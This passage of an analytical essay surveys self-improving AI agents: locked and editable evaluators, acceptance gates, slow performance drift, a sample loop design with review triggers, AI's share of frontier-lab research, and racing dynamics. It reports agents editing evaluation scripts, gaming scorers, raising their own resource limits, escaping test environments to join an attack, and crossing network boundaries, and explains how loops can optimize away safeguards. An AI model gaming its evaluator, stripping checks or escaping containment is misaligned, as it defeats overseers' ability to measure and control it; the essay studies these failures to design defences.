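The zero in the table follows from how the benchmark is built. When the evaluator is locked, the benchmark replaces the reported score with the trusted one, so editing the evaluation script cannot change the score. The results show only that the edits stopped working, which does not support the abstract's stronger claim that locking eliminated the attempts. An attempt is any edit to the evaluation script, and agents could still make such edits under the lock.

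The attempt rate is also suspicious because it is 0.5 for both models. Atinafu and Cohen tested two designs of ordinary agent, with 120 episodes per design for each model and arrangement. If each episode had an independent 50% chance of an attempt, exactly 120 attempts in 240 episodes would occur about 5% of the time for one model and about 0.3% of the time for both. The result is less surprising if 0.5 is a rounded figure. The rate would also be exactly 0.5 if one design always edited the script and the other never did, but Atinafu and Cohen don't give separate rates for the two designs, so we can't tell whether this happened.

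The models were also very small by current standards, with 1.1 billion parameters for TinyLlama and 7 billion for the Qwen1.5 model. A weak model that is told to raise a score may edit the evaluation script without understanding how it differs from the training code. The edits inflated the reported scores, but that does not show that the models knew what they were doing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 much more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its tasks and definitions differ, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to expect a 50% rate from a modern agent.

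Locking the evaluator blocks attempts to edit it but doesn't make a successful edit any less rewarding. Selection stops favoring such edits, but an agent that plans, or that learned to attempt them in earlier training, may keep trying. Even a very good lock may fail once in a long search, so reducing how often the system tries is still worthwhile.

### Fixed and editable parts

*Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that may edit only part of itself. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs to a fixed "kernel", which includes the scorers, hidden data, archive and budget. Its prompts, tools, memory and improvement procedure belong to an editable "genome".

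In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent edit seven kinds of harness file but made the evaluator, run records and model settings read-only. The agent therefore could not disable the evaluator, switch to another model or give the model more time to reason. Held-back tests would miss the last two changes, because they can improve real performance too. Even with these restrictions, ten rounds of edits raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%.

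For the same reason, the optimizer should not be able to change resource limits. Shah and Kathrotia let an optimizer rewrite a whole harness, and it raised the agent's turn limit from 12 to 28. The agent then solved 42.5% of 40 held-out tasks but used about 452,000 tokens per task. They also had the optimizer change one part at a time, with a validation test and a token cap. It again proposed a higher turn limit, but the test rejected the change because it lowered the validation score and exceeded the token cap. The final agent solved 40.0% of the tasks with about 47,000 tokens each.

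Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, fixed the model and the evaluator and had the model propose edits to its own harness. Each edit faces two sets of tasks, one whose run records the model can read and one whose records it never sees. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two success rates, the loop accepts an edit when

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and at least one of them is positive

Across three models and three benchmarks, every final harness did better on both sets. But the second set was also used to decide which edits to keep, so it doesn't independently test the improvement. The rule is also easy to pass by luck, because an edit with no effect has about a one-in-four chance of passing if random variation is equally likely to raise or lower each score.

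A fixed evaluator becomes less useful once most versions of a system score well on it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues address this with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its evaluator only at checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the system compares new evaluators produced by the search with the current one on a fixed set of examples with known answers. It replaces the current evaluator only if the results show with statistical confidence that a new one is better. After a replacement, it erases the old evaluator's scores, because a ranking that mixed scores from two evaluators would be misleading.

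The checkpoints grow further apart to limit the amount of rescoring. If the evaluator changed after every one of 1,000 tests, and the system rescored all earlier results each time, it would need about 500,000 extra tests. With checkpoints after tests 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, it would need only 1,023. The system's protection comes from the fixed examples, since the search itself produces the new evaluators. These examples also limit the system, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, because the evaluator stays tied to what they can measure.

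Developers can keep an evaluator out of a system's reach without using it to screen the system's edits. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let agents rewrite all of their harness except a fixed program that calls the model, runs commands and records the results. A new version had to pass a few engineering checks but did not have to score higher. In the evaluations, the reference answers and grading tests entered the environment only after the agent had finished. Xu found no confirmed cheating in the reported evaluation records, but the harness that GPT-5.6 Luna developed scored below the one it started with.

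Locking an evaluator also does not correct its faults. Agents in the Infinity Machine gamed lenient scorers four times, although they could not edit them. One task was to build the smallest network that adds ten-digit numbers. An agent reduced the official parameter count to one by writing four other parameters into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. In another run, an agent wrote a scorer that ranked worse solutions higher. The system's automatic checks accepted it because they tested whether it recognized valid solutions, not whether it ranked them correctly.

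### Safeguards that the loop can optimize away

A safeguard in code that the system can edit is subject to the same selection as the rest of that code. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that when a system can redesign itself, its permission checks and isolation boundaries become targets of optimization. This doesn't require hostile intent. Suppose a permission check wrongly blocks a legitimate command in 2% of tasks, and those tasks fail. Removing the check raises the score by two points, and the score doesn't measure the harm the check prevented. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version will therefore favor the one without the check.

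Optimization pressure favors keeping checks that help the agent with its task. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the optimizer added code that stopped the agent from finishing without a tested change. This check was editable, but optimization favored keeping it because it improved results. It also worked better than a written rule. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, the number of runs that finished without a tested change rose from three to six after a rules file forbade this, while the code check reduced it to zero. Designers can leave such checks in the harness, but a check whose benefit the score does not measure needs to be outside the harness.

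Even a gate outside the editable code cannot be perfect. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for any computable gate that always reaches a decision, if the candidate's behavior can depend on that decision. The proof constructs a candidate that is an improvement only if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Adding randomness does not help, because a random gate that errs at most a third of the time could be converted into a deterministic one that never errs, which the theorem rules out.

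The theorem does not establish how often a practical gate will fail, and it treats the two errors alike. A gate that rejects every candidate never accepts a bad one, but it also prevents all progress. Designers can therefore choose a cautious gate, even though it will reject some good changes. They can also hide the gate's code and detailed results from the agent, which makes the gate's decisions harder for the agent to predict.

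### Small losses that pass every check

Testing each edit separately can miss damage that builds up slowly. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a loop that improved a telecom customer service agent. In each of five consecutive rounds, the loop added a similar reminder to the agent's instructions. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. A sixth reminder also passed the checks, and compliance fell to 80.7%.

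A reviewing model flagged the last five edits as all the same kind but approved the sixth anyway, because most of the earlier predictions about which tasks would improve had been correct. The loop recovered two rounds later by replacing the accumulated reminders with a structural change.

The gate was supposed to reject any edit that broke a task the agent had already solved. But it gave the agent two attempts, and one success was enough. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the task still counts as solved with probability

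1 − (1 − *p*)²

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that the task still counts as solved |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 96% |
| 70% | 91% |
| 50% | 75% |

Five edits that each lower an agent's success rate on a task by four percentage points could take it from 90% to 70%, and the final check would still have a 91% chance of missing the loss.

The same weakness had a larger effect on GAIA, a benchmark of varied questions for general assistants. With a single harness for all 103 tasks, accuracy peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and fell to 49.5% by the fifteenth. When the loop kept several versions and sent each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks, accuracy ended at its peak of 87.4%. Both results come from the tasks that guided the search, so they probably overstate how well the method works on new tasks, but the difference between the two approaches is still large.

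These were losses of performance, not broken rules, but a safeguard could weaken through small edits in the same way.

Asking the agent to predict the harm from its edits does not solve the problem. In Agentic Harness Engineering, the agent must list the tasks each edit should fix and those it might break, and the next round checks both lists. Lin, Liu and colleagues found that the agent reliably predicted which tasks its edits would fix but failed to predict which they would break.

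Allowing for random variation can make the drift worse. The Infinity Machine's gate accepts edits that lower the score by up to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the current version. If five accepted edits each lowered it by the full 0.03, the score would fall by 0.15 without any single edit failing. Comparing new versions with a fixed earlier one would catch this. The problem has not yet arisen in Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's system, because the gate rejected the only self-written update it tested. That update doubled the cost for a gain of 0.017.

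### A worked design for a small loop

Suppose a coding agent will make 200 edits to its own harness, one per round. The agent can study its results on 100 development tasks. Its results on 100 validation tasks determine which edits are kept, and nobody uses the 100 final tasks until the end. The thresholds below are examples, and a real team would set them after trial runs.

The agent can edit its prompts, memory, tools and the checks it uses on its own work. Everything else is fixed and runs under a separate account that the agent cannot write to: the evaluator, the validation and final tasks, the selection rule, the archive, the logs, the model settings, the permissions, and the limits on time and spending. A new version never receives broader permissions than its parent.

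Each round has four steps:

1. The agent submits an edit and predicts which tasks it will help or harm.
2. A fixed program rejects the edit if it reaches outside the editable folder, and records the attempt.
3. The new version works on the tasks in a fresh sandbox, and a separate machine scores the results with a clean copy of the evaluator.
4. The loop keeps the version if its validation score has not fallen, it is within budget and nothing has triggered a review.

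After every ten accepted edits, the loop also compares the current version with the original and with the best earlier version, running each validation task five times. At a success rate of about 70%, one run per task leaves a random error of roughly 6.5 points in the difference between two versions, and five runs reduce it to about 2.9 points. This comparison would require many more runs if done after every edit, but even occasional use catches losses that the single-run checks miss.

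If the loop merges edits that passed separately, they need to be tested together. Shah and Kathrotia give the example of a new output filter that removes the error message a new check relies on. They also recommend retesting archived versions whenever the safety rules become stricter, because the new rules may forbid a version that was scored under the old ones.

The log contains each edit, its parent, its predictions, its cost, every blocked operation, the score from the agent's own tests, the official score and the full record of each run. In one HarnessX case, an edit raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%, but the run records showed that some of the newly solved tasks had passed by exploiting the evaluator's expectations about format. The agents' notes are also worth reading, because in two of the Infinity Machine's four gaming cases, an agent had described the exploit before the operator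 noticed it in the scores.

| What triggers a review | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| An attempt to change a protected file or read hidden data | Discard the version and read the run |
| The agent's own score exceeds the official one by more than in control runs | Hold the version and compare how each score was computed |
| A gain of more than 10 points from one edit | Hold the version until a person has explained the gain |
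| An edit that removes or weakens one of the agent's own checks | Have a person approve or reject it |
| A loss of more than 6 points against the original or the best earlier version | Return to the better version and test the later edits together |

Discarding versions that try to tamper with the evaluator stops their descendants from inheriting the edit, but it also favors versions whose attempts go undetected. The team can limit this by automatically discarding versions based only on the simplest signals, such as a changed file. A broader audit runs separately and never affects selection, so the loop does not optimize against it.

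To notice a rising attempt rate, the team needs a baseline. It can ask the original agent for 1,000 proposals without scoring them, which takes much less compute than running the loop. If 20 of them (2%) contain an attempt, then at the same rate the 200 proposals in the real run would contain about four. Ten or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so a count that high is enough reason to pause the loop and investigate.

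The team should first check whether the agent legitimately needs something the barrier blocks. If so, the team can provide it through an approved route. The Infinity Machine lets an agent request a new tool, has another agent write it with tests, and reruns those tests in the kernel before the tool becomes available.

If there is no such need, the team can ask the original agent for another batch of proposals under current conditions. A higher rate of attempts in that batch would suggest that the model, the tasks or the instructions have changed. If only the later versions attempt more, they probably inherited the cause, and the team should return to a version from before the increase. It should also test the barrier again and look for any way an attempt can still improve the official score. Another written warning might reduce the number of attempts, but it wouldn't stop them from improving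 the score.

A falling rate of attempts also needs checking, because the detector may have stopped working. The team can test the detector by inserting a few harmless edits that it should flag, then removing them before selection. If the detector misses them, the recent attempt counts are unreliable, and the loop should stay paused until the team has repaired the detector and rechecked the versions accepted since its last successful test.

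## Limits on self-improvement at frontier laboratories

A frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable models, has far more to protect than one evaluator and one folder of editable files. Its staff and AI systems share thousands of different tasks, and each generation of models helps build the next. The process gets closer to a closed loop whenever an AI system takes over a step where a person used to read the change.

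### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that by August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, according to the Associated Press's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents involved, and how a company divides its computing power.

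*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. To calculate the share, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. It rated none of the work as fully autonomous, but more than 90% as at least a collaboration between people and AI.

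Claude was therefore rating Claude's role in the work, and the result depends on where it drew the line between collaborating and leading. Claude collaborated on more than 60% of the work without leading it. If the rater wrongly classed one in ten of those tasks as led by Claude, that would add six or seven points to the 26% rated as Claude-led. An error of that size is too small to explain the rise since February.

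People see little of this activity. In August, a monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system examines finished work, marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. The block rate does not measure how often agents attempt prohibited changes, because it includes dangerous operations of every kind and leaves out any the monitor failed to recognize.

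Code review is changing in the same way. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change before it is merged. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chatbot service. It is therefore a useful extra check, but a poor substitute for a human reader who might notice two lines that overwrite an accuracy score.

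### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Writing more code does not necessarily produce better models faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether it has done so at Anthropic. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

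Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results of several analyses. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
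| Range under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The result for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It may also be lower because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

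AI's share of the acceleration is even less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with other factors probably playing a larger role in late 2025. If the contributions add up, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

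Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's statement that it found no bottleneck strong enough to prevent further acceleration.

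METR found that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's researchers told METR of signs that this could change soon.

### Where to draw the line

Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) summarizes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's confidence interval includes values below and above a twofold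 speedup, so the benchmark estimate alone cannot show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier rate, so that 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and algorithms must improve three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

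research output ∝ √(labor × experimental computing power)

Tripling the output with the same computing power then takes nine times the labor. Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, but it shows how AI could do a great deal of research labor while overall progress only doubles.

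A threshold based on speed is a poor guide to prohibited changes, because a slow loop that can rewrite its own evaluator may accumulate more of them than a fast loop whose evaluator is locked. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson looks instead at how the process is arranged. She asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

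*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates research assistance from autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems generate, evaluate and implement successive improvements with little human direction. It requires anyone who claims the autonomous kind to specify how much people are involved, and where. Conitzer raises the case in which people only supply more hardware. He also compares people who approve steps they no longer understand to a bail judge who may hesitate to overrule software that labels the defendant high-risk. Such people formally control the process but may add little to the automated evaluation.

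A useful rule would prohibit a change if the AI system that proposes it can also influence the decision to keep it. Routine development would break this rule if, for example, the same model wrote a training script, reviewed it and reported the result, and nobody else checked the work.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that even a simple limit can be hard to maintain. In July, the company discovered that its agents had left their test environment and that hundreds of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 18, it announced new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

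Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. The new rules required such monitoring for every run with models at or above the level of one called Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and refer suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also isolated risky work from the internet more strictly, so that no single failure would let an agent out.

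On September 20, a research model crossed a forbidden network boundary during testing. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) notes that this was the first such breach OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its new safeguards. OpenAI disclosed the breach on September 25 and said it was again pausing training of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system with further simulated attacks.

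OpenAI already had a rule that the September model should have no internet access. The technical controls meant to enforce it failed, even though the company had strengthened them only weeks before.

The monitoring also leaves an agent time to act. Under targets OpenAI set in August, an alert could take up to 30 minutes after the monitors surfaced a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. An agent can take many actions in an hour, so such monitoring can limit the damage from a breach but cannot replace a working barrier.

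### Whether optimization pressure caused the breaches

In its August announcement, OpenAI named reward hacking as a growing risk, along with deception and unauthorized access, but did not name it as the cause of the July incident. For the September attempt, the company cited "a gap in our controls over network restrictions", which explains why the attempt succeeded but not why the model made it.

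Optimization pressure is a plausible explanation. The September agent was working on an information-search task, and crossing the boundary to get outside help could have improved its answer and raised its score. But the agent may also have found the opening by chance, or earlier training may have taught it to treat any restriction as an error to work around, as the AI Scientist's coding assistant treated its time limit. Reward-seeking of the kind measured in o3 is another possibility.

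The July incident involved too many agents for an isolated accident to be likely, but the cause cannot be inferred from their number. Copies of the same model share the same tendencies, so a thousand of them are closer to one repeated case than to a thousand independent cases. To establish that optimization pressure caused the incident, OpenAI would need to show that runs which crossed the boundary scored higher, and that later versions of the model tried to cross it more often than earlier ones.

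The breaches also differ from most of the cases discussed so far because the agents exceeded a limit on what they could reach, rather than modifying their own code or evaluator. The breaches are evidence that capable agents get through barriers, which matters because a self-improvement loop depends on barriers of the same kind.

### The case for limits and the case for continuing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wants governments to intervene. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) calls on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. He also wants investment in technology to verify how computing hardware is used, which could support an agreement that includes China and the United States. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, told the Associated Press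 that fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause because its safeguards were strong enough as long as they held, and it supported this with a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), partly supports this argument. It agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public risk report understated the acceleration.

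The companies give other reasons to continue. Their executives point to possible advances in science and medicine, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. However, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models and wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Anthropic also expects the figures on Claude's share of research to change if companies coordinate on a slower pace.

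Both sides assume self-improvement could go far. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts this and asks what the "self" refers to. A laboratory's process includes models, test programs, training data and people, and a model that gets better at one part may not get better at the others. Salvaggio points out that recent gains are concentrated in tasks a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, because training rewards checkable answers. METR acknowledges that its estimate has the same limitation.

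He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received the research questions of unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded their attempts. The agents handled the engineering, but they did not respond well to feedback or recognize when an approach had failed. Models have improved quickly since then, so the experiment is weak evidence about what they will be unable to do next year. It is better evidence that a benchmark index can rise faster than research judgment.

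Salvaggio's question also bears on prohibited changes. According to a technical paper he quotes, anyone who builds such a loop assumes that an automatic signal can replace a person's judgment. Each time a laboratory automates another judgment, it adds a signal that the process can exploit. If the "self" includes the programs that produce those signals, improving the system and tampering with its evaluator can be the same act unless the designers specify which parts must not be changed.

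Conitzer objects that nobody has a clear framework for predicting the outcome of recursive self-improvement. At an event in October 2026, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which starting it would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to ensuring that an AI system would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members were imagining different futures: a stronger version of today's AI, a system that acts independently in the physical world, or one whose reasoning people could not follow at all. Fixing security flaws is a sensible precaution for the first future but nearly irrelevant to the third. Conitzer wants more clarity about which to expect before anyone starts.

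### Two rivals and one decision

A company may believe that starting a self-improvement process is dangerous and still start one because its rival will. Conitzer models this as a game between two players. A player that starts a process gains 1, and each process that either player starts does expected damage *r* to each player.

In the first case, the risks add together, and starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does. If *r* is below 1, both start and each ends with 1 − 2*r*, which is negative when *r* is above ½. When *r* is between ½ and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by starting but both would be better off if neither did. When *r* is above 1, starting also hurts the player that starts.

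The risks may instead overlap completely. If such processes either always end in disaster or never do, a second process adds no danger. The table shows one player's result in both versions when *r* is 1.5.

| Who starts | Risks add up | Risks overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only this player | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the rival | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When the risks overlap, a player's best choice depends on what the rival does. Starting lowers the player's result from 0 to −0.5 if the rival holds back, but raises it from −1.5 to −0.5 if the rival starts. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both players start and one in which neither does, and both players prefer the second. Conitzer compares the worse outcome to two neighbors who keep lighting candles in a house that may be highly flammable, each reasoning that the other's candles could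 burn it down anyway. He suspects that companies could end up in the worse outcome out of habit, because each expects the others to keep pushing ahead.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose the first process does damage *r* and a second adds a fraction *s* of that. Joining a rival that has already started then adds harm of *sr* and brings a benefit of 1. At *r* = 1.5, the benefit exceeds the added harm as long as *s* is below two-thirds. The argument that "they will do it anyway" is therefore strongest when the dangers are shared, which is also when an agreement to hold back would be easiest to keep.

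This matters for proposals like Brakel's. With overlapping risks and *r* above 1, a company has no reason to start if it can verify that its rival has stopped, so reliable inspection might be enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the company would still gain by starting, so an agreement would also need penalties. The model leaves out differences between the players and treats the decision as one made all at once, whereas laboratories are automating their research one task at a time.

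### Automating alignment research

In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem. According to The Next Web, which calls the evidence preliminary but striking, the agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. The demonstration suggests that AI systems could speed up safety research as well as capability research.

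Such research can produce false gains, like any other search for a high score. For example, agents scored on reducing a model's deception could change the test or train the model to recognize tests. A lower measured rate of deception would not show whether the agents had followed their rules, so the tests need the same protection as any other evaluator.

Conitzer welcomes AI help with alignment research but considers fully automating it close to a contradiction. If people hand over the work entirely, their last piece of alignment research is building the automated researcher, and they won't correct any mistakes it carries into later work. He doubats that people can get this right while they disagree about which dangers it should address. If companies start recursive self-improvement anyway, he would rather they run automated alignment research alongside it than do nothing, but he calls relying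 on such research a "Hail Mary".
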